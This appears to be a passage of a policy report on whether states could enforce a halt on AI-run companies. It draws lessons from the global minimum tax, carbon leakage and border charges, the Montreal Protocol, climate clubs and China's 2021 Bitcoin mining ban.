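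A high-tax country can defend itself by taxing royalties and interest as they leave for a haven, but membership of a union may prevent this, as it prevented Denmark from turning away a company with a British charter. The European treaties forbid Germany to tax a royalty paid to Luxembourg, though it may tax one paid to Bermuda, so a group with a modest office in Luxembourg can pay the royalty there first and then send it on to Bermuda. About 77% of the profit that leaves the European Union's high-tax members first goes to havens inside the Union, but 46% ends up in havens outside it.

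### A tax that does not need the haven's consent

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax for large multinationals. They negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, which calls the minimum tax "Pillar Two". The law firm Debevoise, in *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026), describes the aim as an effective rate of at least 15% on a group's income in each place where it operates. A group therefore can't offset a low rate in Bermuda with a high one in France.

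Suppose a group reports a profit of 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven takes 5, and the agreement requires another 10. Three kinds of state can collect it, in this order:

1. The haven can collect the 10 itself, by adding a domestic top-up tax to its ordinary one.
2. If it doesn't, the state where the group's ultimate parent company is based can charge the parent, under what the agreement calls the income inclusion rule.
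3. If the parent's state doesn't either, other states where the group operates can charge its local subsidiaries, under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group pays 15 in every case, so the haven's low rate no longer saves it money and the haven has no reason to keep the rate low. The haven keeps all 15 if it collects the top-up itself, but only 5 if it leaves the remaining 10 to other governments. Because Bermuda would lose money by staying out, the designers of the tax didn't have to threaten it or persuade it that tax competition was wrong.

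The tax makes an exception for real activity by letting a group deduct an allowance for its payroll and physical assets in a country before the top-up is calculated. If the allowance in the haven were 20, other states could apply the missing ten percentage points only to the remaining 80, and would collect 8. In January 2026, the countries in these negotiations agreed on a package that added further relief for tax incentives linked to real activity. Bloomberg Tax, in *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* (2026), calls this a return to the original aim of preventing profit shifting without discouraging genuine investment.

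The allowance is sensible tax policy, but it does not deter the kind of relocation that would matter most in a halt. An automated factory has almost no payroll, but its machines and buildings still count towards the allowance. A country could therefore still use low taxes to attract AI-run factories, though not companies that would have only a postal address there.

Early results for havens look much as the design predicts. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes an October 2026 *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were moving out because of the increase. His figure is a share of companies, though, and a few large ones could take most of the profit with them. John Vella of Oxford University's Centre for Business Taxation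 expected longer-term effects to take several years to appear, since companies will want to see how the rules settle.

Extra revenue for Guernsey also doesn't mean that multinationals are paying more tax overall. Andrew Leahey of Drexel University, whom Speck also quotes, thinks governments should look at the companies' total tax and whether they still gain by shifting profit. Speck wonders whether havens will start to compete through tax incentives instead. The minimum tax had already been weakened by the time it began. The legal journal eucrim, in *Research Team Published 2024 Report on Global Tax Evasion*, reports that it had been expected to raise global corporate tax revenue by nearly 10%, until a growing list of loopholes reduced its effect.

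Governments also took decades to introduce the tax. A European Commission committee proposed a minimum rate of 30% for the whole Community in 1992, but governments began to apply a minimum rate only in 2024, at 15%. By then, the share of foreign profits in havens had risen well above its 1990s level.

### The American exemption

The United States objected specifically to the third collection rule. Under it, a foreign subsidiary of an American group could owe extra tax on the group's American profits, even though the United States had never adopted the agreement. American officials saw this as a foreign tax on American income. *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, published by the legal news service Mondaq, explains that the OECD considered the rule crucial because it gave each country the choice of joining or seeing others collect the tax.

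On its first day in office, in January 2025, the Trump administration withdrew the United States from the project. In May, Congress proposed section 899, which would have imposed extra American taxes on certain payments to people and companies connected with countries that had "unfair foreign taxes", including any country that used the third collection rule. In June, the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed in principle to exempt American groups. The administration then encouraged Congress to drop section 899, and the tax bill passed without it. Many other countries in the negotiations worried that the concession would put them at a disadvantage, but on 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted it. The OECD's secretary-general called this a "landmark decision" in the 
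organisation's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

The arrangement, known as "side-by-side", applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. A group whose ultimate parent is in a qualifying country can choose to have its top-up tax under the second and third rules set at zero, on both domestic and foreign profits. It must still pay any domestic top-up tax that a haven charges. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, points out that American groups also remain liable for 2024 and 2025.

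To qualify, even a powerful country must meet the conditions listed in a second Mondaq article, *The New Pillar Two Framework*. These include a statutory corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15%, a suitable system for taxing foreign income and no material risk that companies will pay less than 15% on domestic profits. The American federal rate has been 21% since 2018, just above the 20% threshold. Other countries may apply, but in January 2026 only the United States had qualified. Debevoise notes that the wider group of countries and territories that accepted the arrangement will reassess it by 2029.

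The American position has some merit. Since 2018 the United States has had its own minimum tax on some foreign income. Gidron and colleagues find that the share of foreign profits American multinationals booked in havens fell from more than 50% in 2018 to 41% in 2023, while the share for other countries' multinationals rose from 27% to 31%. But American multinationals still used havens more than others did, so the exemption covers the companies that relied most on the practice the global minimum tax was meant to prevent.

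It also partly restores havens' ability to attract profits with low tax rates. Suppose an American group has a profit of 100 in a haven that charges 5% and has no domestic top-up tax. Before 2026, other participating states could collect the 10 still due under the minimum tax. Now they can't, although the group may still owe US tax. A haven whose clients are mostly American might therefore attract more of them by repealing its top-up tax. Before 2026, repeal would have gained it nothing, because other states could have collected the tax instead. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda were still expecting their windfalls in October, which suggests they had not yet done this.

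Companies also have a new reason to become American. A group with a parent elsewhere stays under both collection rules, even if some of its intermediate holding companies are in the United States, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. To escape them, the group would have to move its parent. A Mondaq briefing, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*, raises the possibility that some groups will do this, but gives no example of one that has. If a halt exempted one great power, AI-run companies elsewhere would have a much stronger reason to move there, because moving would save the whole business rather than a few percentage points of tax.

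### Ending bank secrecy

Governments have had more success against individuals who hide money in foreign bank accounts. Since 2017 more than 100 countries and territories have begun to require their banks to report accounts held by non-residents. The banks report to their own government, which automatically sends the information to the tax authority where each owner lives. Unlike the minimum tax, this system depends on the haven's cooperation, because a foreign tax office can't easily find out what a bank knows about its customers.

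The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimates in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that the exchange of bank information has cut offshore tax evasion by a factor of about three. Before 2013, households held financial wealth equal to 10% of world GDP in havens, and much of it was undeclared. About 25% of offshore wealth now goes untaxed, according to The Wire's *New Report Calls for Global Minimum Tax on Billionaires*. In Denmark, the exchange may have closed up to 70% of the gap in tax on offshore wealth, according to the Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026). Boas, Collin and colleagues examined data from 26 countries in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* and found that cross-border wealth was still concentrated in havens. The owners' governments now receive information about much more of it.

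Tax authorities don't hear about all the wealth their residents hold abroad. Collin studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man with many customers in participating countries. Smaller entities, rather than the bank, had the duty to review and report 81% of the wealth that belonged to those countries' residents, and they had weaker incentives to comply. This could make it hard to trace the owners of AI-run companies through their banks, because a company that wanted to hide its owner could be the one responsible for reporting that owner.

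The United States is unusual here too. American law requires foreign banks to report on American customers, but the Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026) notes that not every country has an agreement that obliges the United States to send information back. Some other countries have not joined the international standard at all. The system has still cut evasion sharply, which suggests that an agreement can work without every country if those outside it don't hold too much of the business.

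### Can another state top up a prohibition?

The minimum tax is effective against a small haven because France can collect the tax that Bermuda doesn't, and a company loses the same amount either way. France has no such substitute when another state refuses to close an AI-run factory. It can't close that factory itself, and closing one in France would leave the one abroad running.

France and its allies could try to remove the reason for running the factory by applying the same collection rules at a rate of 100%. If the factory earned 100 and its host took 5, they would charge the group's parent or its other subsidiaries the remaining 95. Few human investors would keep a business on those terms. But the allies would have nobody to charge if the factory belonged to a company like Bayern's, with no human members, no foreign parent and no subsidiaries in the halting states. If such a company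 also sold only to other AI-run companies in the refusing state, it could keep operating as long as its income covered its costs.

The incentives would also differ. A haven that joins the minimum tax gains the 10 that would otherwise go to someone else, whereas a host that joins a halt gives up the factory and all its income from it. The halting states could compensate the host, but they would have to use their own money. Enforcing the minimum tax also brings in revenue every year, while a prohibitive tax on AI-run companies would raise less the better it worked, and nothing if it succeeded completely.

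A state could reach further by forbidding its residents to own, finance or manage an AI-run company anywhere in the world, much as many states already forbid theirs to bribe foreign officials. The exchange of bank information between states would help to find those who disobeyed. Like control over customers, such a ban would work best early on, while companies still depended on human owners and lenders.

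Tax authorities can also tolerate failures that might defeat a halt. A government that fails to tax a quarter of offshore wealth still collects tax on the rest, but if a quarter of AI-run production survived a halt, it could grow until it replaced everything the halt had stopped. In 2025, the threat of a retaliatory tax was enough to win the United States an exemption from the minimum tax. A large state that wanted an exemption from a halt would have more at stake.

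## Factories: offshoring, carbon leakage and trade measures

When companies move profits to a tax haven, the factories that earned them usually stay put. Economists studying how often factories move too have mostly looked at pollution rules, because rich countries tightened theirs from the 1970s while many of their trading partners did not. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, dirty industries then move to the countries with lax rules. Researchers usually test a weaker claim, which can be true even if almost no factories move. This claim, the pollution haven effect, is that stricter rules lead a country to import more, or export less, of the goods those rules make more expensive to produce.

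These studies show how firms respond when one government raises their costs and others don't. They can't show directly what a halt would do, because none of the rules they examined required anyone to stop producing.

### American pollution rules

Early studies found little evidence of a pollution haven effect, and a few found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) argued that the method used in these studies was flawed. They tracked trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 American manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. Over that period, the average sector's spending on pollution control rose by 448%, while its value added (roughly, its sales minus what it paid its suppliers) rose by 180%.

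Levinson and Taylor compared each sector with its own past and found that the sectors whose pollution costs had risen most also had the largest increases in US net imports from Canada and Mexico. A snapshot of this trade is misleading, because the United States bought dirty goods from Canada, which presumably had strict rules, and relatively clean ones from Mexico, which presumably had lax ones. They think the likely reason is that Canada has natural resources, which are dirty to process, and Mexico has cheap labour.

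Levinson and Taylor also corrected for a bias in measured costs. If a rule drives a sector's dirtiest products abroad, the products still made at home are cheaper to clean up, so the sector's average cost understates how strict the rule was. They therefore predicted each sector's costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, such as local incomes and pollution from other industries. This more than doubled the estimated effect for Mexico and raised the one for Canada by half. But the predictors failed one of the standard statistical tests of their validity, so the larger estimates are less reliable.

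Even the larger estimates are modest. For the average sector, pollution costs rose by 0.64% of value added, which increased annual net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada. That was about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. The average sector shipped $15.6 billion a year, so the extra imports equalled about 0.6% of its output. For the twenty sectors whose costs rose most, the more cautious method puts the increase in combined net imports from the two countries at $339 million, or about 1.6% of output. Levinson and Taylor warn, however, that an average effect may not hold for extreme cases.

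Extra imports are also not the same as leakage. *Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that American trade studies of this kind don't consider how and where American policy affects foreign production. A Mexican factory might have met the new American demand by selling less to other buyers rather than producing more.

### Carbon leakage under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, but none for China or India. The United States refused to ratify it, arguing that it would put American firms at an unfair disadvantage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, asked whether the countries with targets had started to import the carbon they no longer emitted. They calculated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods that 40 countries traded with one another in 12 industries between 1995 and 2007, including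 emissions from suppliers such as power stations.

They found that a country with a target imported about 8% more of this embodied carbon from a country without one than it otherwise would have. About half of the increase came from importing more goods and the rest from dirtier production. A second method, which they treat as a lower bound, gave 2%, and leaving out China and the former communist countries gave 3%. The effect was most reliable in five industries, among them basic metals, paper, and the group that includes cement and glass. Wood products and textiles seemed unaffected.

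Aichele and Felbermayr say the 8% can't be compared with a leakage rate, because they had no estimate of how much the targets had reduced emissions at home. Suppose a country had been importing 100 million tonnes of embodied carbon, so that the extra 8% was 8 million tonnes. Leakage would be 10% if its target had cut domestic emissions by 80 million tonnes, but 80% if the target had cut them by only 10 million.

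Economists usually estimate leakage rates by simulating the world economy. Most of the forecasts for Kyoto that Aichele and Felbermayr cite lie between 5% and 40%, but one, by Mustafa Babiker, reaches 130%. Leakage can exceed 100% if the foreign factories are dirtier than the ones they replace. Some leakage comes through fuel prices instead of factories. When the regulated countries burn less fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, a halt could lead other states to use more chips, because chips would become cheaper once the halting state stopped buying them.

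Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, reviewed simulations and studies of past policies and found no clear conclusion about how large the problem is. His subtitle gives his estimate as "some, but not too much, probably".

### Europe's carbon market

Since 2005 the European Union has capped emissions from its heavy industry and power stations. A plant must hold a permit for each tonne it emits, and firms can buy and sell the permits. The system applies throughout the European Economic Area (the Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), so a firm would have to move outside the area to escape it.

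Few studies of the EU carbon market's early years found carbon leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, combined trade data with the market's administrative records. They measured the policy's strictness in four ways and found no evidence of leakage with any of them. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied 1,122 multinationals, which should find it easiest to shift work from a European plant to one elsewhere. Between 2007 and 2014, these companies did not move emissions out of Europe in response to the carbon market.

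German industry invested more outside Europe between 2005 and 2022, but carbon prices don't seem to have been the cause. According to the Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024), the share of German firms' foreign manufacturing equity invested outside the European Economic Area rose from 52% at the end of 2005 to 68% at the end of 2022. But the heaviest emitters didn't expand abroad faster than other firms after the reforms of 2013 and 2021 made permits scarcer, as they should have if firms were leaving to avoid the carbon market. They already had more capital outside Europe than other firms when the market opened, perhaps because energy was cheaper there, though the Bundesbank thinks some may have moved early because they expected the market.

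These results come mostly from years when permits were cheap and regulators gave many of them away. The permit price rose from about €30 to more than €80 during 2021, and the Bundesbank's data end in 2022, which leaves little time for a firm to choose a site abroad and build on it. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage*, which covers 2013 to 2020, reports results contrary to research on the earlier, more lenient years. The Bundesbank also cites a contrary finding by Böning and colleagues that firms in the carbon market cut their emissions per unit of output in Europe but partly offset this with higher emissions elsewhere.

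### Why most factories stay

The simplest explanation for low leakage is that the rules didn't cost much. In Levinson and Taylor's data, pollution control cost 1.22% of value added in the average sector and 11.8% in the worst affected, which smelted metals such as copper and aluminium. Few managers would move a plant to save 1%. European firms also received many of their permits free, and some could pass the cost of the rest on to customers.

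The dirtiest industries are also unusually hard to move. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that the American industries with the highest pollution costs were the least geographically mobile. A cement works or a smelter is expensive to build, and its owner can't move it. Its products are heavy for their price, so shipping them far is expensive, and it relies on trained workers and on suppliers who know its needs. Nicolas Koch, an economist who studied German firms in the carbon market, said in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors because high capital costs make relocation expensive.

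Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, found almost no average effect on German multinationals' investment outside the EU, though the estimate was imprecise. But a small number of firms with less capital tied up in plant increased their investment there by about 52%, with a margin of error of 47 percentage points either way. These firms emitted little carbon, so this shift hardly affected the climate. Regulated firms in general also set up about 28% more subsidiaries outside the EU than similar unregulated firms, again with a wide margin of error. Koch and Basse Mama suspect that these regulated firms were preparing to move later.

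Most of these reasons for staying disappear if a government bans production instead of making it more expensive. An existing plant gives a company a reason to stay only while the company can use it. Suppose the automated battery maker's plant earns 30 a year after running costs, and an identical plant abroad would cost 200 to build. If a pollution rule costs the company 5 a year at home, it would need forty years to recover the 200 by moving, so it stays. If the government closes the plant, the company earns nothing at home and could earn 30 a year abroad, so it would recover the 200 in under seven years.

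Foreign rivals would also gain more from a closure than from a rise in costs. A battery maker loses a few customers if its costs rise by a few percent, but if it has to close, all its customers will look for another supplier. The low leakage in the carbon studies is therefore a poor guide to how much production a halt would move abroad. It is better evidence about milder measures, such as the reporting duty in Critch's story, and it suggests that the strict countries in that story may have overestimated the risk of keeping the duty.

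### Europe's border charge

Governments can reduce leakage by paying firms to stay. The European Union did this by giving free emissions permits to carbon-intensive industries that faced foreign competition. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* that the permits substantially overcompensated firms for the risk that they would leave. They argue that each permit should go where it most reduces the chance of a damaging relocation, so firms that would stay anyway should get few. In a halt, the equivalent of a free permit would be permission to keep operating, so a government could not grant it widely without giving up the halt.

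The alternative is to charge imports the carbon price that domestic producers pay. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has done this since 1 January 2026 for iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. An importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide released in making the goods. According to Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), this obligation is reduced to reflect the free permits that European producers still receive and any carbon price already paid abroad.

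Suppose a German firm imported 1,000 tonnes of steel from a Turkish mill in early 2026, and the mill emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel. The calculation has four steps, in which only the certificate price is a real figure:

1. The steel carries 2,000 tonnes of emissions.
2. If a European mill would have received free permits for 1,400 tonnes, the importer owes certificates for the other 600.
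3. At the first quarter's price of €75.36, the certificates cost €45,216, or about €45 per tonne of steel.
4. If the Turkish mill had already paid €15,000 for the same emissions under a Turkish carbon price, the importer's bill would fall to about €30,000.

The fourth step gives Turkey the same reason to collect the money itself as a tax haven has under the global minimum tax.

The charge depends on measuring emissions at the foreign mill. Producers must calculate emissions for each installation, and verifiers must normally visit in the first year and at least every two years after that, according to The National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). An importer without such data can use a default value for the product and country, which the Commission has raised above the national average as a precaution. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU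 CBAM* puts the list of these values at 2,400 pages. Flexport's *2026 CBAM Update* (2026) calculates that Indonesian hot-rolled steel could cost as much as €580 a tonne on default values alone, although Flexport, a freight company, sells customs advice and has chosen a dramatic example. Because of the defaults, a mill doesn't escape the charge by withholding its data, and a low-emission mill has a strong incentive to accept inspection.

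The first year's results are mostly administrative, because importers have yet to pay. SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* reports that they can buy certificates for their 2026 imports only from 1 February 2027 and must hand them over by 30 September. In the first six days of January 2026, importers declared about 1.66 million tonnes of goods, 98% of it iron and steel. The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits* lists Turkey, China and India first among the main countries of origin. It also reports that more than 12,000 firms had applied for authorisation by 7 January and about 4,100 had received it. These figures show that customs offices can run the system, but it will take years to establish whether it reduces leakage.

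Turkey has responded to the deduction much as one would expect. It passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued the rules for its own carbon market in August 2026, which Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026) presents as the country's response to European policy. The border charge was probably not the only motive, since Turkey also aims to reach net zero emissions by 2053. The Commission has said that it will recognise Turkey's market, along with carbon pricing in China, India, South Korea, Britain and elsewhere. But SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that importers can deduct only what the producer actually paid, after subtracting free permits and rebates, so a government can't secure the deduction with a carbon price that it refunds.

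A foreign group can reduce the charge by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, with no change in its total emissions. An importer can avoid the charge by buying finished parts instead of steel. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to some of these goods and adding measures against circumvention. The charge also doesn't help a European mill that loses a sale in Brazil to a competitor with no carbon costs. A European government that closed its AI-run battery plants could use similar measures to keep foreign batteries out of Europe, but they wouldn't apply to batteries sold in Brazil.

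### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It put pressure on non-member states and their firms. Members agreed to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and, later, to stop selling to them. They also agreed not to import products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it already met the treaty's limits.

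The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that no world government can force a state to sign a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty has to enforce itself, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Most environmental treaties fail because a state that leaves saves the whole cost of cutting its pollution and still benefits from everyone else's cuts. Barrett had shown in an earlier model that such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little more than the states would have achieved separately.

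An invented example shows what a trade ban changes. Ten identical states can each cut their pollution at a cost of 5, and each cut gives all ten states a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. But a state that stopped cutting would still receive 9 from the others' cuts and pay nothing, so an agreement to cut would not last.

Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 1, and that members don't trade with non-members. A state that joins still pays 5 and gains 1 from its own cut, but it also gains trade with members and loses trade with non-members. If seven of the other nine states are members, it gains 7 in trade and loses 2, so it is better off by 1 overall. If only six are members, it gains 6 and loses 3, so it is worse off by 1. There are now two stable outcomes, one where every state joins and one where none does, and the treaty's designers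 have to get membership past the tipping point between them.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Several large developing countries still held back until 1990, when the members created a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

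Barrett also asks why anyone believed the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members, since a country that restricts trade usually hurts itself too. The restrictions protected members' producers from cheap foreign CFCs and prevented leakage that would have undone members' efforts, so members had good reason to carry them out. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and refrigerators kept working. The substitute for an AI-run company would often be a more expensive company run by people. Consumers would notice the higher prices, which would make a threat to exclude cheap foreign goods harder to believe.

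### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would all keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members. He preferred this to a charge on the carbon emitted in making each import because it would be much simpler, and because a tariff on every product would hurt non-members more.

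Nordhaus modelled a climate club, whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. He divided the world into fifteen regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all of the regions. At $100, participation was still far from complete even with a 10% tariff, because the regions outside would rather pay the tariff than meet the carbon price.

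The model leaves out some of what governments would do. Non-members could retaliate with tariffs, a danger Aichele and Felbermayr also see in carbon charges at the border. A club would probably need to change trade law as well, because its tariffs would punish a country for its climate policy regardless of what it exported. The model's most useful finding here is that the penalty for staying out has to rise with what the club asks of its members.

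### Tracing the work of AI-run companies

Customs officers can enforce the border charge and the Montreal ban only if they know which goods each covers. Steel arrives with papers that name the mill, and an inspector can visit the mill and measure what it burns. A battery from an AI-run plant would be almost as easy to trace to its factory, but an inspector would find it harder to tell whether AI runs the plant. A person in the control room may be running it or may only be approving the software's proposals.

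Services are much harder to trace than goods. If a German firm buys a drafted contract, an engineering drawing or a piece of software from abroad, the file arrives over the internet and never passes through customs. It may look the same whether a person or a machine produced it. An AI-run company could also sell through a small firm with human staff in a country that had joined the halt, and the buyer might not know who had done the work.

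The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol faced a version of this problem. Some products contained CFCs, while others, such as electronics, had only been cleaned with them. The treaty required its members to consider banning the second group too, and they decided that this wasn't practical. The output of an AI-run consultancy is like those electronics, because the government objects to how it was made.

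A government could partly address this by adapting Europe's use of default values. It could presume that a foreign service came from an AI-run company unless the seller proved otherwise, and require verifiers to visit the seller's office. This might work for large contracts with known suppliers, where the buyer has a reputation to protect and the payment passes through a bank. The European Union already requires foreign sellers of digital services to collect value-added tax from its residents. But a tax can still raise revenue when some sellers evade it, while a halt would have to reach nearly every seller.

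*The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* finds strong leakage among services only in transport and machinery rental, and attributes three quarters of all observed leakage to metals, machinery and transport equipment. Most services use little carbon, so Kyoto gave them little reason to move. But a halt would give an AI-run software firm a very strong reason to move, and such a firm is closer to Koch and Basse Mama's mobile German companies than to a steelworks. It would still need data centres abroad.

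Nordhaus's tariff avoids the tracing problem, because customs officers would only need to know which state the goods came from. A coalition could impose it on a refusing state's steel, cars and clothing in response to what its software firms did. For this to work, the coalition would have to make up a large part of that state's market, and the penalty would have to exceed what the state gained by refusing.

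The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a refusing state sells goods worth 10% of its national income to the coalition. A 5% tariff would cost it at most about 0.5% of its income, even if its exporters absorbed the whole charge. That might persuade it to adopt a modest carbon price. But if AI-run companies added one percentage point a year to its growth, it would be ahead within the first year. Now suppose the coalition ended all trade with it, costing it 8% of its income. With one extra point of growth a year, it would take between eight and nine years to make up the loss, and many governments would give in before then. With ten extra points, it would take less than a year.

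## Computing: China's Bitcoin mining ban and Singapore's data-centre pause

The pollution rules made production more expensive but did not forbid it. China went further in 2021 and banned Bitcoin mining, an industry that needs almost no workers. At the time, China hosted nearly half of the world's mining. Miners run specialised computers that guess numbers until one meets a condition in the Bitcoin software. Whoever finds such a number adds the next block of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and receives new bitcoins and fees. About every two weeks, the software adjusts how hard it is to find a number, so that miners worldwide keep adding a block roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are running.

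A Bitcoin mine needs machines, electricity and a network link. It has few staff, and no customers who care where it is. Most AI-run companies would depend on more than that, so mining probably shows how much an automated industry can move when very little ties it to one location.

### From ban to recovery in six months

China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban, according to figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). In May 2021 a Chinese government committee called for a crackdown, and in June provincial authorities closed the mines. Worldwide mining power fell by 38% that month (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*).

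Bitcoin's total computing power took about six months to recover. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the lowest point to 27 June 2021, at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s; one exahash is a billion billion guesses). Analysts infer this figure from how quickly miners find blocks, which is partly luck, so the estimate for a single day can be much lower than the average for the surrounding month. By 21 December the total was 194 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

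The table shows how the shares changed. The first three columns use Cambridge's figures. The last is an estimate by Luxor, a firm that sells services to miners (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*).

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | near 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
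| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Most of the jump in the American and Kazakh shares between April and August came from China dropping out of the total, which raised every other country's share, rather than from Chinese machines moving abroad. The United States already had 31% of the mining outside China in April, and Kazakhstan had 15%. Absolute capacity is a better guide. American capacity rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, with most of the gain coming after August.

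Kazakhstan gained mining capacity quickly and then lost much of it. Its capacity peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. The country was willing to host firms looking for cheap power, but its grid couldn't supply them all. Repeated power cuts late that year, and a week without internet in January 2022, forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on mining and began to close unregistered mines. By mid-2026, after years of electricity rationing and tighter rules, Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s, while the world total had grown much larger.

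### Hidden mining

China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was near zero in July and August 2021 and 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that much secret capacity in a month, so the figures must be misleading, most likely because of how the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collects them. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and divide the rewards. The Centre's *Methodology* explains that a few pools, with about a third of the world's mining power between them, report which countries their members' internet addresses are in. A miner who connects through a server abroad therefore appears to be abroad. The Centre recorded substantial mining in Germany and Ireland that summer, although it knew of hardly any mines in either country.

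Cambridge researchers think that many Chinese miners carried on secretly after the ban, hiding their location behind foreign servers until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones again. They relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. But hiding a miner's location doesn't change the world's total mining power, which fell in June by nearly as much as China's whole share. Most Chinese machines must therefore have stopped for at least a few weeks, and some later restarted in China.

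Five years after the ban, hidden mining continues in China. Luxor estimates it at about 115 EH/s in mid-2026. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), also from Luxor, gave 145 EH/s for late 2025. Luxor attributes the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, in the north-west. Its estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of mining software, so they aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Still, 115 EH/s is more than half of the world's total before the ban, although modern machines do far more work per unit of electricity and the number of machines has grown much less than computing power.

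Venezuela shows another way for a banned industry to survive. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its mining capacity rose from about 5 EH/s in March to about 6 EH/s in June. According to a specialist whom Philpot cites, the state owns most of the mining, and the police go after private miners who draw on the household grid. Under a halt, a government could likewise close private AI-run companies and keep its own.

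### Why the ban removed so little

The formula *s*(1 − *L*) roughly describes the ban's effect on the world total. If world mining power just before the ban is set at 100, China had 46. In December, when the total had returned to about 100, China had about 21, so about 25 points had stopped there for good and other countries had added about 25. Leakage (*L*) was therefore close to 100%.

The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because some of the growth abroad would have happened anyway. American capacity had already risen by two thirds between January and June 2021, and the price of Bitcoin reached a record that November, which gave miners everywhere a reason to expand. The calculation also shows that the ban failed in two ways. Miners in other countries replaced the mining that China stopped, and nearly half of the original Chinese mining was still running, or running again, inside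 China. The second failure isn't leakage, and no treaty with other states would have prevented it.

The machines were easy to move. A mining computer is roughly the size of a shoebox and works in any shed with enough power and ventilation. Chinese miners already moved their machines every year from Xinjiang, which has coal power, to Sichuan, where the rainy season brings cheap hydropower. Over the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%.

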